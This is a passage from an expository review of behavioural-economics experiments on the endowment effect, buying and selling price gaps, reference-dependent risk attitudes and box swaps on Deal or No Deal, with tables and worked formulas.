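Loomes, Starmer and Sugden followed up with *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), which shows how the prices moved. They put 175 students in groups of five or seven. One lottery gave a 19% chance of £18 (expected value £3.42) and the other an 81% chance of £4 (expected value £3.24). Sellers owned the ticket and buyers had £9 in cash. To discourage haggling, the computer asked students whether they would trade at particular prices, instead of asking for their maximum or minimum. After each round, the students learned the price and whether they had traded. The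 table gives the average valuation of the people who set the price.

| Round | £18 lottery, selling | £18 lottery, buying | £4 lottery, selling | £4 lottery, buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5.40 | £3.75 | £3.34 | £2.96 |
| 2 | £4.66 | £3.75 | £3.22 | £2.96 |
| 3 | £4.25 | £3.63 | £3.08 | £2.83 |
| 4 | £4.07 | £3.81 | £3.07 | £2.89 |
| 5 | £3.87 | £3.89 | £2.98 | £2.84 |
| 6 | £3.83 | £3.64 | £3.02 | £2.87 |

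The gap between market selling and buying prices narrowed almost entirely because sellers lowered their prices. It fell from £1.65 to 20p for the £18 lottery and from 38p to 15p for the £4 lottery, and neither final gap differed significantly from zero. Across all 175 students, the average gap fell from £1.46 to 53p for the £18 lottery and from 60p to 40p for the £4 lottery, and both final gaps were still significant.

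This again fits market discipline, but the contrast between prices and individuals is less firm than it looks, because there were only 33 groups and their results varied a lot. Based on a rough calculation from that spread, the data are compatible with a remaining gap of 50p in the market price of the £18 lottery, about the same as the individual gap.

Individual prices also moved towards the pattern predicted by expected utility with random error, in which about as many people ask less than they bid as ask more. In the first round, 121 students asked more for the £18 lottery than they bid for it, and 34 asked less. By the sixth round, 89 asked more and 66 asked less. Practice removed much of the bias in people's prices, but the spread of the differences between their asking prices and bids hardly changed.

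Practice didn't make the students' prices agree with their choices. At the end of the session, they chose between the two lotteries. 49 students chose the £4 lottery but had asked more for the £18 one in the first round, and 10 did the opposite. With sixth-round asks, the numbers were 42 and 19. With bids, they were 39 and 10 in the first round and 41 and 12 in the sixth. Unequal noise in choices and prices could produce some of this imbalance, but if the students had discovered stable preferences, their prices and choices should have become more consistent, and they didn't. The closing of the gap is therefore weak evidence that expected utility describes experienced traders in general.

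Loomes and colleagues suggested two reasons why the gap faded but the inconsistency did not. Sellers may at first treat the auction as haggling and then learn that this loses them sales. Or loss aversion may weaken. Someone who repeatedly plans to sell a ticket if the price is right may stop thinking of keeping it as normal, so selling it no longer feels like a loss. If the first explanation were right, buyers should also have stopped haggling and raised their bids, but their bids fell slightly.

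### Price cues that last

The random-error and market-discipline explanations both imply that an irrelevant cue should lose its influence as people gain experience. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) tested this with 204 students in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* In one part of the experiment, each student owned a ticket that had a 95% chance of paying £1 and a 5% chance of paying £50, for an average of £3.45. The students took part in eight rounds of a median-price selling auction.

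Before the first round, the students picked a range from a list to guess the price that another group would reach. One list started at "£20 or more" and went down, while the other started at £1 to £2 and went up to "£5.10 or more". Both lists covered every possible price, so neither gave any information about the price. In the first round, the median student with the high list refused offers up to £10.05, compared with £5.40 for the median student with the low list.

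Isoni and colleagues had assigned the lists at random, so market discipline should have brought the two sets of prices together. In the eighth round, the average market price was still £6.33 with the high list and £4.38 with the low one. More rounds might have narrowed the difference further. Isoni and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate where the prices were heading and got £6.35 and £4.75, though this difference was only weakly significant.

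In the other part of the experiment, people with a poor lottery traded alongside people with a much better one, and the price had to fall between £7 and £9. Owners of the poor lottery, worth £3.40 on average, could easily sell at that price, so they lost nothing by overpricing it and their asks could drift upwards. Later, Isoni and colleagues put people with the same lottery together, so that overpricing became costly. This discipline weakened the effects of shaping in some cases but did not eliminate them. Isoni and colleagues concluded that people have underlying preferences of some kind, but that prices can have a lasting influence on how people express them.

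### Seeing the lottery played out

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's students learned the price after each round but not what the ticket would have paid. Outside the laboratory, people often find out how something they sold or kept turned out. Lindsay ran repeated markets in which some groups saw the lottery played out every round and others did not. The gap between buying and selling bids persisted in the groups that saw the outcomes and faded in the others. If practice with the auction only removed mistakes, the gap should have faded in the groups that saw the outcomes too.

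In another of Lindsay's experiments, the gap faded when everyone had the same information about the lottery but persisted when some traders knew more than others. Caution makes sense when information is unequal, because an uninformed buyer is most likely to get a ticket when a better-informed owner thinks it is a bad bet. When Lindsay switched groups between the two arrangements, people did not adjust immediately. They seem to have kept pricing habits that no longer made sense, and people who come to a laboratory from everyday bargaining may do the same.

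### Sports-card dealers

An hour of practice may be too little to reveal the effects of experience. John List therefore ran experiments, published in 2003 and 2004, at shows where people trade sports cards and collector pins. He gave people one item and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Those with little trading experience usually kept what they had, while the most experienced traders showed no endowment effect.

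One of the 2004 experiments repeated Knetsch's swaps of mugs and chocolate at a sports-card show. Among ordinary visitors, 77% of those who received a mug preferred the mug, compared with 19% of those who received chocolate. Among dealers, 53% of those who received a mug preferred it, compared with 56% of those who received chocolate. The dealers had no special experience with mugs, so knowledge of the goods does not explain why they differed from the visitors.

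Experience may not have been the cause, either, because people who don't mind parting with their possessions are more likely to become dealers. List found some evidence that trading itself reduced the effect, but he did not assign people to be dealers. Two other experiments avoided this problem by assigning the experience. In 2010 Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard made some participants give up their goods in a series of exchanges, which eliminated their reluctance to swap in a later test. Lindsay instead gave people experience of tasting, owning or choosing crisps and lemonade, and an endowment effect remained. Practice in trading may therefore matter more than familiarity with the goods, although the two experiments differed in other ways. Both used ordinary goods, as List did, so they are only indirect evidence about lotteries, whose owners know the odds and the prizes.

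### Disliking a bad deal

The endowment effect may arise because sellers dislike being underpaid. Most explanations based on loss aversion assume instead that sellers dislike losing the good. Isoni cites a 2005 study in which Thomas Brown asked people to think aloud while setting prices. Fewer than 3% of the reasons they gave concerned the pain of giving something up, while 17% concerned getting a good deal or avoiding a bad one.

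Isoni's model of "bad-deal aversion" starts with a lottery that is worth γ to a person, whether she owns it or not. She also expects it to trade at some price p. For every pound by which a deal beats that price she gets extra satisfaction α, and for every pound by which it falls short she suffers β, which is larger than α. If p is above γ, her prices are

WTA = (γ + βp)/(1 + β) and WTP = (γ + αp)/(1 + α)

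If p is below γ, α and β change places. In both cases the gap is

WTA − WTP = (β − α)|γ − p| / ((1 + α)(1 + β))

Suppose a lottery is worth £3 to a trader who expects a price of £5, and that α is 0.25 and β is 1. She asks £4 as a seller and bids £3.40 as a buyer. If she expects a price of £3 instead, she asks and bids £3, so the gap disappears.

The model accounts for most of the auction results. As people see prices, their expectations and bids move towards those prices, which produces shaping. In a median-price auction, the person who sets the price ends up expecting roughly what the lottery is worth to her, so the gap disappears from the market price but not from everyone's bids. The model can also explain why, in Knetsch, Tang and Thaler's experiment, asks were higher and bids lower in the ninth-price auction from the first round, before anyone had seen a price. People who understood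 the rules could have anticipated the prices.

For a lottery with a known expected value, the model predicts that a risk-neutral person who expects the ticket to trade at that value will show no gap between her selling and buying prices, even in the first round. Loss aversion over the ticket itself predicts a gap in this case too. But a cautious person who values the ticket below its expected value, and regards the expected value as the fair price, will ask more than she would bid.

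Weaver and Frederick, in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect* (2012), proposed a similar theory, whose main version leaves out the pleasure of a good deal. In that version, a reference price above a person's own valuation raises only the selling price, and one below it lowers only the buying price. To test this, they offered 159 people a lottery ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $2.50. Just before stating a price, people read either that the ticket had a two-thirds chance of being worth nothing, that such tickets paid 83 cents on average, or that it could win as much as $2.50. Another 368 people priced a hypothetical ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $250. They read either that the most common price people would pay was $5, that the average price people would pay was $24, or that the ticket paid $83 on average.

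| | Low reference price | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 prize, sellers | $0.91 | $0.87 | $1.45 |
| $2.50 prize, buyers | $0.44 | $0.82 | $0.84 |
| $250 prize, sellers | $38 | $44 | $85 |
| $250 prize, buyers | $12 | $22 | $25 |

With the small prize, the gap between selling and buying prices almost vanished when people read the expected value. Loss aversion over the ticket doesn't easily explain this, because the ticket was the same in every condition. Neither does expected utility, because all three statements followed from odds that everyone already had. Buyers responded mainly to the low reference price and sellers to the high one, whereas a statement that simply made the ticket look better or worse should have moved both prices together.

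The theory is less well supported for the large prize, since sellers asked for twice as much as buyers offered even in the middle condition. Weaver and Frederick suggest that some people there had the $83 expected value in mind instead of the $24 they had just read. That may be right, but the theory can fit almost any gap if the reference price can be whatever people were thinking of. It is also odd to treat a two-thirds chance of nothing as a reference price. Weaver and Frederick do not rule out loss aversion over goods either. They cite an experiment in which people who had owned a mug for 20 minutes asked more for it than people who had just received one.

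Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, measured the beliefs that the earlier studies had only inferred. In their first experiment, sellers of a water bottle asked a median of £4 and buyers offered £1, yet the two groups had nearly the same beliefs about what water bottles cost in shops. Sellers generally asked for about what they thought an item of that quality should cost, while buyers would pay only a bargain price.

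Achtypi and colleagues add that in experiments with gambles, sellers' prices tend to be closer to the expected value than buyers' prices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's £4 lottery fits this pattern, as the average ask in the first round was 25p above expected value and the average bid was 34p below. Their £18 lottery does not, as the average ask was almost £2 above expected value and the average bid only 51p above. If those sellers were comparing offers with a reference price, that price was probably well above the expected value, perhaps because they were thinking of the £18 prize.

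## Sprenger's experiments on giving up a gamble or a sure sum

Haggling habits and beliefs about a fair price can widen the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. Sprenger (2015), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, therefore looked for an endowment effect without owners, prices or trade. He asked some students which sure sums they would take in place of a fixed gamble, and others which gambles they would take in place of a fixed sum. Under expected utility, both questions should reveal the same attitude to risk. Sprenger expected students to be more cautious when the sum was fixed, based on a theory in which the reference point can be a lottery.

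### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, took the reference point to be what a person has recently come to expect, not what the person owns. An employee who expected a salary of $100,000 and gets $90,000 feels a loss, even if $90,000 is a raise. If someone expects r and gets w, their utility is

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

Here m is consumption utility, the ordinary utility of money, and μ is gain-loss utility. In the simplest version, μ(z) is ηz when z is a gain and ηλz when z is a loss, so η sets how much gains and losses matter compared with the money itself. For small sums, we can take m(w) to be w.

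An unexpected extra dollar adds 1 + η to utility, and a missing dollar subtracts 1 + ηλ. If η is 1 and λ is 3, these are 2 and 4, so a loss counts twice as much as a gain overall. A λ of 3 in this model therefore means about the same as a λ of 2 in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, which has no separate term for consumption utility.

Someone who expects a lottery compares what they get with everything they might have got. If they expected an even chance of $0 or $100, then $50 feels partly like a gain of $50 and partly like a loss of $50. When the outcome is uncertain too, the model averages over every pair of outcome and reference amount, as if they were independent draws. In the model, a person who expects a coin toss for $10 and then plays it has a 1 in 4 chance of winning $10 while comparing it with nothing, and a 1 in 4 chance of winning nothing while comparing it with $10. There is only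 one coin, but treating the outcome and the reference amount as independent is meant to capture the disappointment of losing a toss that one could have won.

### What the model predicts for each task

Suppose a person expects an even chance of h dollars or nothing, and can swap it for a sure c. Keeping the gamble is worth

h/2 + ηh/4 − ηλh/4

and taking the sure sum is worth

c + ηc/2 − ηλ(h − c)/2

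When c is h/2, the two options have equal utility for any η and λ. With h = $10, η = 1 and λ = 3, each option's utility is 5 + 2.5 − 7.5 = 0. The person dislikes the uncertainty, but taking $5 doesn't get rid of it, because $5 falls short of the $10 they might have had. The certainty equivalent is therefore $5, so a loss-averse person looks risk neutral.

Now suppose the person expects the sure c, and can swap it for a gamble that pays h with probability p and nothing otherwise. Keeping the sum brings no gain or loss. The gamble is exactly as good when

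p(1 + η)(h − c) = (1 − p)(1 + ηλ)c

The left side measures the possible gain and the right side measures the possible loss. With h = $10, c = $5 and the same η and λ, this becomes 10p = 20(1 − p), so p is 2/3, while a risk-neutral person would accept a chance of 1/2. Kőszegi and Rabin call this difference an endowment effect for risk, meaning that people are less averse to a risk they already expected than to the same risk when it is new.

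This result depends on the assumption of independent draws. In Robert Sugden's 2003 theory, people compare the outcome with the reference state by state, so someone who expects a gamble and keeps it never feels a gain or a loss. With the same numbers, that person would want $6.67 to give up the coin toss for $10. Kőszegi and Rabin thought such a strong taste for risk implausible.

Their model also implies an ordinary gap between selling and buying prices. A seller who expected to keep the $10 coin toss would ask $5, while a buyer who expected to keep her money would bid $3.33. The gap is smaller than the one in the formula that treats a lottery like a mug, and no seller asks more than the top prize.

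Expected utility predicts no difference between the two tasks, because both use the same equation:

u(c) = p·u(h) + (1 − p)·u(0)

If an even chance of $10 is worth $4 to someone, then $4 must be worth an even chance of $10. Prospect theory with a fixed reference point changes the utilities and probabilities in the same way in both tasks, so it predicts no difference either. Older theories of disappointment, in which people compare each outcome with the gamble's certainty equivalent, also predict no difference. As with selling and buying prices, random errors that average zero would leave no difference between the average answers.

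### The two experiments

In his main experiment, Sprenger recruited 136 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. Each session used only one of two kinds of task. In the first, students chose between a fixed sum, such as $10, and a chance of winning $30 that rose from 0% to 100% over 21 rows. Most students took the sure sum in the early rows and switched to the gamble further down, and the row where they switched gave their probability equivalent. The fixed sums ranged from $6 to $26. In the second, students chose between a fixed gamble, such as an even chance of $30 or nothing, and a sure sum that rose from $0 to $30 over 22 rows. The row where they switched gave their certainty equivalent. Both groups also did versions in which the gamble's worse outcome was $10 instead of nothing.

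Sprenger labeled the options A and B in the instructions and never mentioned trading, so the students had no reason to haggle or to treat anything as a gift. He paid each student for one randomly chosen row. He excluded 14 students who switched back and forth between the options on a page, most of them in the group with fixed gambles. Including them did not change the results.

The median student was close to risk neutral when the gamble was fixed. With a fixed sum, most answers were risk averse, and the odds of a risk-averse answer were three to four times as high as in the fixed-gamble group. Fitting the Kőszegi and Rabin formula to the fixed-sum answers, with η set to 1, gave a λ of 3.41. By the conversion above, this means losses weighed about 2.2 times as much as gains, nearly the same as Tversky and Kahneman's figure.

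Since the two groups contained different people, Sprenger also used data he and James Andreoni had collected from 76 people who did both tasks. When the sure sum was fixed at $10, they wanted a 54% chance of $30 on average to give it up. When the gamble was fixed, a 31% chance of $30 was enough to make the gamble worth $10. A risk-neutral person would require 33% in both tasks, while the model with λ = 3 predicts 50% for the first and 33% for the second.

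In the model, λ affects a person's answer when the sum is fixed but not when the gamble is fixed, so the two answers should be almost unrelated. Later surveys found only weak correlations between measures of this kind.

### What people took as the reference point

The model fits these results only if people treat whichever option stays fixed as what they expect. Sprenger argues that this is plausible because the fixed option came first on the page and caught the students' attention. But Kőszegi and Rabin usually assume that people correctly foresee their own choices. Under that assumption, someone who will choose the gamble expects the gamble, whichever option is fixed, so the difference between the tasks should disappear. Sprenger's results contradict that version of the theory, but they support the formula for gains and losses when it is combined with an assumption about attention.

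An older explanation doesn't need a lottery as a reference point. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) found serious discrepancies between the two methods. They suggested that when the sure sum stays fixed and only the chances change, people see the gamble's outcomes as a gain and a loss relative to that sum. When the gamble is fixed, people may see every outcome as a gain. With nearly linear utility and little distortion of probabilities, this also gives risk neutrality when the gamble is fixed and caution when the sure sum is fixed.

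In another set of tasks, Sprenger had some students compare a fixed gamble between $30 and $10 with a changing gamble between $30 and nothing. If the fixed option was the reference point, then the reference point was usually a lottery. The λ of 3.41 from the earlier tasks closely predicted the median answers, and students with a higher λ in those tasks were also more cautious in these (the correlation was 0.48). In the reverse task, the fixed gamble was between $30 and nothing. The model predicts risk neutrality in this case, but the prediction failed at intermediate probabilities. More students switched back and forth on this task, so confusion may explain some of the failure.

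Later evidence is less favourable to Kőszegi and Rabin's model. In theories with a lottery as the reference point, an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks against the lottery's other outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger, in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, changed the ranking of outcomes and measured whether their weights changed. Standard estimates for the same people implied changes of 20 to 40%, but the measured changes were between −3% and +3%. They conclude that this rules out both Kőszegi and Rabin's model and the 1992 version of prospect theory. The difference between the two kinds of list may still be real even if the model that predicted it is wrong.

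### Errors that pull answers to the middle

A price list may itself create the difference. Someone who is tired or unsure may switch near the middle of the list. If the fixed sum is $10 and the prize is $30, a risk-neutral person would switch at a 33% chance of winning, so switching near 50% looks like caution. These errors don't average to zero, so they could produce the difference even under expected utility.

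Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give a reason why even careful people might do this. In their model, people have a noisy sense of which option is better, and the noise is greater when they trade a bigger prize against a smaller chance. When a comparison is hard, their answers move towards the centre of the available range. As a result, when people state certainty equivalents, they overvalue unlikely prizes and undervalue likely ones, and the pattern reverses when they state probabilities. Shubatt and Yang found this reversal in their experiments.

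A pull to the middle can be tested because it affects small and large sums differently. The table shows the chance of winning $30 that a person would want in exchange for various fixed sums. The last column shows a risk-neutral person's answers, each moved halfway to 50%.

| Fixed sum | Risk neutral | Loss averse (λ = 3.41) | Risk neutral, pulled to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 20% | 36% | 35% |
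| $10 | 33% | 52% | 42% |
| $20 | 67% | 82% | 58% |
| $26 | 87% | 93% | 68% |

For the $6 sum, loss aversion and a pull to the middle can't be told apart. For $20 and $26, the pull makes people look fond of risk, while loss aversion still makes them look cautious. Sprenger used about as many sums above the middle as below it, and reports that the median answers fit the loss-averse curve well. A pull to the middle could still have affected the size of the difference, but it can't easily explain all of it.

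The experiment with 76 people is weaker evidence because its only fixed sum was $10, where both explanations predict caution. Still, if everyone were risk neutral apart from the pull toward switching in the middle, the average could not exceed 50%, even if they all switched there. It was 54%, but with so few people, that excess could be chance.

Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, tested list errors directly with 1,089 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka. An earlier study in Afghanistan, co-written by Sprenger, had concluded that people have a special preference for certainty. Vieider showed that random switching would produce the same result, and that the apparent preference reversed when he redesigned the list so that random switching predicted the opposite. In the Afghan data, 69% of people switched at the same row on two lists, although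 that row implied very different attitudes to risk on each.

Vieider then put the risk-neutral answer in the middle of the list, so that a tendency to choose the middle couldn't make people look risk averse. He asked people for their certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of 450 rupees, and the average was 215 rupees. Each person then saw a fixed sum based on their own answer and stated what chance of 450 rupees would be as good. The average was 62%, and Vieider took the excess over 50% as evidence that the reference point had shifted.

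Some of that excess probably comes from rounding. The sums seem to have risen in steps of 45 rupees and the chances in steps of 10 points, and Vieider carried forward the first sum that each person accepted. A perfectly consistent person who valued the gamble at exactly 215 rupees would first accept 225. They would then want slightly more than a 50% chance in exchange for 225, so they would switch at 60%, close to the 62% that Vieider found. His experiment shows that list errors can be large, but the answers Sprenger's participants gave for the larger sums are better evidence that these errors don't explain everything.

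Lists may also change how much risk people take overall. *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, by Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice was in a list than when it was presented alone. Sprenger used lists for both tasks, so this effect could explain the difference between them only if it were stronger in one task. But it is a reason to be wary of concluding that people were risk neutral when the gamble was fixed, rather than just less cautious than in the other task.

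### People who weigh gains more than losses

The predictions so far assume that everyone is loss averse. A person with λ below 1 is gain-seeking, which means they give gains more weight than losses. The prediction reverses for this person, who would give up a fixed $5 for a less than even chance of $10.

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, gave 500 students in San Diego lists like Sprenger's. In one, students chose between a sure $5 and a chance of $10, and in the other, between nothing and a gamble that could win $3 or lose $3.50. The median λ was 1.42, and 28% of the students were gain-seeking. The team also measured λ from how much work students would do for uncertain pay and from how much people preferred an object they had just received. Each time, between a quarter and a third were gain-seeking.

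These people can hide the effect of expectations in an experiment on swapping objects. Campos-Mercade and colleagues ran one with 1,024 people in Bonn. In the first stage, each person received one of two objects, such as a USB stick or a set of pens, and said how much they liked and wanted each and which they would keep. The researchers estimated λ from these answers. In the second stage, everyone received one of two different objects, such as a picnic mat or a thermos, and chose whether to swap it for the other. Some could keep their object if they wished. For the rest, a draw forced a swap half the time, whatever they had chosen.

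If a swap may be forced, asking to keep a thermos amounts to a coin toss between the thermos and the mat, whereas agreeing to swap makes the mat certain. A loss-averse person dislikes the toss because, whichever object they get, they feel the loss of the other. In the version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model that the researchers used, the person tries to keep an object worth X only if

X ≥ Y · [1 + 0.5(λ − 1)] / [1 − 0.5(λ − 1)]

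where Y is the value of the other object. With λ = 1.5, the thermos must be worth at least 1.67 times as much as the mat. With λ = 0.5, the person enjoys the toss and tries to keep the thermos even if it is worth only 0.6 times as much. Without forced swaps, both simply choose the object they like better. The threat of a forced swap should therefore make loss-averse people more willing to swap and gain-seeking people less willing.

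On average, the threat had no effect. In both conditions, 38% of people chose to swap, well below the 50% expected if ownership made no difference. If everyone were loss averse, this would count against the idea that expectations set the reference point. But the effect depended strongly on λ. The researchers estimated that the threat lowered willingness to swap by about 23 percentage points for someone with λ = 0.5 and raised it by about 21 points for someone with λ = 2.5.

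The average effect can mislead even when most people are loss averse, because gain-seekers may react more strongly. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 75 become 10 percentage points more likely to swap and 25 become 30 points less likely. The average effect is zero. If the 25 instead become 40 points less likely, the average effect is −2.5 points, which has the opposite sign from what the theory predicts for the typical person. This may be why earlier experiments with forced swaps gave small or contradictory results.

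In the second stage, people with a higher λ swapped less when they were free to keep their object and more when a swap might be forced. A habit of keeping things wouldn't explain this, because it would make the same people swap less in both conditions. Some people may have preferred their first object, such as a USB stick, simply because they liked it, but that shouldn't matter in the second stage, which used different objects.

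This version of the model predicts that the effect changes sign at λ = 1, but the change came at about 1.5, so some mildly loss-averse people reacted like gain-seekers. It also doesn't explain why people with a high λ were reluctant to swap in the ordinary condition, though another version by Kőszegi and Rabin can. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that ownership and limited attention matter as well as expectations.

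People's λ also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait that carries over from lotteries to other decisions. Among the students in San Diego, the λ estimated from lotteries had a correlation of only 0.09 with the λ estimated from work. Only the λ estimated from work predicted how the students' effort changed when the researchers changed their expected earnings.

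## Swapping boxes on Deal or No Deal

Liking a thermos better could explain why someone keeps it instead of swapping it for a picnic mat, but preference can't explain a refusal to swap one sealed box for another when both have the same chance of holding each prize. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2009), in *Endowment effects?*, studied such swaps on the television show *Deal or No Deal*, where a box could hold up to half a million euros. They concluded that contestants show only a weak endowment effect. The title of their 2006 version, *Loss Aversion? Not with Half a Million on the Table!*, made a bolder claim. That claim holds only if loss aversion predicts that contestants will refuse to swap, and only some versions of the theory predict this.

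### The rules and the first offers

Each contestant owns a sealed box and knows the list of prizes, but not which box holds which prize. The Italian show has 20 boxes and the French and British shows have 22. The contestant opens the other boxes a few at a time, and each prize she reveals can't be in her own box. Between rounds, a "bank" either offers cash for her box or lets her swap it for any other unopened box. The game continues after a swap. It ends when she sells her box, or when she has opened all the others and takes the prize in hers.

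Contestants on *Deal or No Deal* open boxes without knowing what is inside, so each remaining prize is equally likely to be in any unopened box, including their own. Swapping boxes therefore doesn't improve their odds. Swapping does help in the Monty Hall puzzle, because the host knows where the prize is and deliberately opens a losing door, which makes the other closed door the better bet.

The offer to swap could still be a clue to what the contestant's box holds. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) report in *Deal or No Deal?* that the banker in the French and Italian shows knows what the boxes contain. A banker who offered swaps mainly to people with good boxes would give them a reason to refuse. The first offer in the Italian show gives no such clue, because the rules require at least one swap offer per episode and the banker's first offer is always a swap, whatever the contestant's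 box holds. In nearly all of the 100 Italian episodes, 14 boxes remained when the banker made this offer.

The French and British banks could choose whether to offer a swap. The French bank did so in 41 of 49 episodes, up to four times in one game. The British bank did so in only 63 of 355, usually when the contestant had turned down the last cash offer and two boxes remained.

| Show | Contestants offered a swap | Accepted the first offer | Swapped at least once |
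|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41 | 19 (46%) | 30 (73%) |
| Italian | 100 | 40 (40%) | 47 (47%) |
| British | 63 | 27 (43%) | 27 (43%) |

Contestants accepted the first offer least often in Italy, where it contained no information, so suspicion of the banker probably doesn't explain most of the refusals.

### What the theories predict with two boxes left

Suppose two boxes remain, one empty and one containing h euros. A contestant with wealth w has expected utility ½u(w + h) + ½u(w) whether she keeps her box or swaps it, so expected utility theory predicts that she is indifferent, however risk averse she is. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna show that she is also indifferent with more boxes, and when she expects further cash offers that depend only on the remaining prizes.

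Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008), in *Third-generation prospect theory*, make a different prediction. They combine the distorted probabilities of prospect theory with Sugden's state-by-state comparison, so keeping the box never brings a gain or a loss. If the contestant swaps, she gains h if her old box was empty and loses h if it wasn't. With a linear value function and undistorted probabilities, the swap is worth

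½h − ½λh = −½(λ − 1)h

This is negative whenever λ is above 1, so a loss-averse contestant refuses. With h = €10,000 and λ = 2, the swap is worth −€5,000 to her. To make her indifferent, the bank would have to add a bonus k such that h + k = λ(h − k), which gives

k = h(λ − 1)/(λ + 1)

or €3,333 in this example. A gain-seeking contestant, whose λ is below 1, swaps without a bonus.

Blavatskyy and Pogrebna also use prospect theory to derive that the contestant will refuse to swap, and state that this holds for any reference point. But their reference point includes the content of the contestant's own box. If she instead compares her winnings with a fixed sum, such as zero or the average remaining prize, both boxes offer the same gains and losses with the same chances, so she is indifferent whatever her λ.

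They also claim, questionably, that their derivation covers Kőszegi and Rabin's model. In that model, the outcome and the reference amount are independent draws, so only the chances of winning each prize matter. A swap doesn't change those chances, so the contestant is again indifferent. Schmidt and colleagues point out that, in this model, someone who refused to swap would have to prefer a lottery to itself. Frequent swapping is therefore evidence against loss aversion only if contestants take their own box as the reference point.

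As evidence that they do, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna note that 90% of the Italian contestants who swapped didn't open their old box next. Those who swapped at the first offer opened an average of 5.6 other boxes before their old one. But someone opening 13 boxes in random order would leave the old one for later 92% of the time, and would open an average of six others before it. The contestants seem to have treated the old box like any other.

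A contestant could refuse to swap boxes without being loss averse. Birnbaum (2017) discusses models in which sellers give more weight to the better outcomes and buyers to the worse ones. A contestant who values her own box as a seller and the other box as a buyer would refuse to swap even if she gave losses no extra weight.

### Comparing the swaps with coin flips

If indifferent contestants decide as if tossing a coin, half of them should accept an offer to swap boxes. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna tested this separately in each country among contestants who received only one swap offer, and could not reject a 50% acceptance rate in any country. But the groups were small, and the French one had only 14 people.

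The original analysis did not pool the first swap offers from the three countries, but doing so gives a stronger test. Contestants accepted 86 of 204 offers, or 42%. If they were equally likely to swap or keep their box, they would accept 102 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 86 is about 2.2 standard deviations below that. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 40. Contestants probably lean towards keeping their box, but the data fit true acceptance rates anywhere from about 35% to 49%.

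Blavatskyy and Pogrebna emphasise a different figure, the share of contestants who swapped at least once, and argue that these people clearly show no endowment effect. The trouble is that this share rises with the number of offers. Someone who accepts only 30% of the time has a 76% chance of swapping at least once in four offers. Among the French contestants, 14 received one offer, 8 received two, 15 received three and 4 received four. If they had all tossed coins, the expected number swapping at least once would be

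14 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.875 + 4 × 0.9375 ≈ 29.9

and the actual number was 30. The French figure of 73% is therefore just what coin flips would give. In Italy, 72 contestants received one offer and 28 received two, so coin flips would give 57 people who swapped at least once. Only 47 did, again about two standard deviations too few.

Third-generation prospect theory does much worse if λ is near 2. Without error, it predicts that nobody would swap. With Fechner noise, an acceptance rate of 42% would require the standard deviation of the noise to be about 2.5 times h, or €25,000 in the example. A contestant that erratic would also accept €500 for the same box more than a third of the time, although the box is worth €5,000 on average. But in the first two rounds, the contestants Post and colleagues studied in other countries all refused the bank's offers, which ranged from 6% to 21% of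 the average remaining prize, depending on the country and round.

Mild loss aversion fits the swaps better. With λ = 1.1, noise of about a quarter of h would produce an acceptance rate of 42%. Alternatively, contestants may differ, with loss-averse people always refusing and gain-seekers always accepting. In the previous experiments on expectations, more than a quarter of people were gain-seeking, so such a mixture is plausible. If contestants do differ in this way, those who receive several offers should give the same answer each time.

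### One swap but seldom two

Most French contestants changed their answer. The table shows what people did with their first two offers.

| First and second answers | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 1 | 3 |
| Accepted, then refused | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, then accepted | 11 | 7 |
| Refused both | 3 | 10 |

Of the 27 French contestants, 23 swapped exactly once. If a person accepts each offer independently with the same probability q, the chance of exactly one swap in two offers is 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. This limit applies to people with a constant endowment effect, to people who toss coins and to any mixture of the two. Even if all 27 contestants tossed coins, which makes a single swap most likely, 23 or more of them would swap exactly once only about once in 6,000 tries.

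The 19 French contestants who received a third offer show the same tendency. Over three offers, 12 of them swapped once, 5 swapped twice, 2 never swapped and nobody swapped three times. If they had decided by coin flip, about seven would have swapped once and about seven twice. In a regression controlling for the remaining prizes and personal characteristics, having already swapped cut the odds of accepting another offer by about 80%.

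The Italian pattern is weaker. Just over half of the contestants with two offers swapped exactly once, and coin flips could easily have produced all four numbers. The second offer usually came at the end of the game, when two boxes remained, so the first offer may have had less influence on how contestants responded to the second.

Blavatskyy and Pogrebna describe this pattern but don't explain it. People may become more attached to a box they have picked themselves. French contestants receive their first box from an adjudicator, but choose the replacement. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, describe an experiment by Ellen Langer in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted more than $8 on average to give it up later, compared with $2 for those who had been given one.

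Attachment to a chosen box would explain why people rarely swap twice, but not why 11 of the 14 French contestants who refused the first offer accepted the second. Perhaps people who don't care which box they have feel they should say yes once. Or they may be trying to answer at random, and people who do that tend to alternate too much. In either case, expected utility with independent errors doesn't describe the sequence of answers, though it comes close to the overall acceptance rate.

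### A small preference for staying put

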